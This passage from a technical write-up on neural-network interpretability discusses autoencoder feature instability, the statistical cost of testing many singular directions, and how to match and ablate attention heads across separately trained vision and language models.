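Gentile and colleagues describe two further weaknesses of autoencoders. Training on similar data can produce quite different sets of features, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, a "dog" feature might stay inactive for poodles because a "poodle" feature activates instead, so removing "dog" would leave the model able to recognise some dogs. Melander and colleagues found that their autoencoders gave nearly the same results with different random seeds, but they compared the combined features for each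 class, which could hide differences between individual features.

Smaller units are also harder to test statistically. The 144 heads of ViT-Base contain 9,216 singular directions, so testing each direction instead of each head lowers the Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold from about 0.035 percent to 0.0005 percent. Each direction will usually have a smaller effect than its head, and redundancy and self-repair can also hide the effect of removing it.

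### Finding the same head in another model

If a study finds that head 5 in layer 9 carries colour, another team can't check this by removing head 5 in layer 9 of a model they have trained themselves. The heads within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, gives a model that computes exactly the same thing, so the numbering depends on the random starting weights. (A fine-tuned copy of the same model is different, because it inherits the original numbering.)

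Researchers have to match heads between models by what the heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads across separately trained language models by their attention patterns, which are directly comparable when the models receive the same input. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses attention patterns to find heads that attend to the previous word, but notes that the pattern alone doesn't establish a head's function.

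The number of heads that do a job can also vary between training runs. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, small language models trained from different seeds all developed at least one head that attended to the previous word, and some developed two. If the number of colour heads varied in the same way, removing one might ruin colour naming in a model that has only one and do almost nothing in a model that has two. The second result would look like a failed replication even though both models use colour heads.

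The best evidence that roles recur in image models comes from Zhou and colleagues' work on units. They trained five copies of a place-recognition network from different starting weights. They then trained a simple classifier on measurements from three of the copies, such as class selectivity, to predict which of the 365 classes removing a unit would harm most. The classifier was correct about 39 percent of the time on the other two copies. No comparable study of single-head ablation across separately trained vision transformers seems to exist.

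Such a study should not choose the matching head by its ablation result. Every model has some head whose removal harms performance on colour the most, so this method would always find a match. A fairer test would choose the match by comparing the heads' outputs, then measure how much removing it harms performance on colour and shape in new images. It should also remove the closest few matches together, in case they share the job in the new model.
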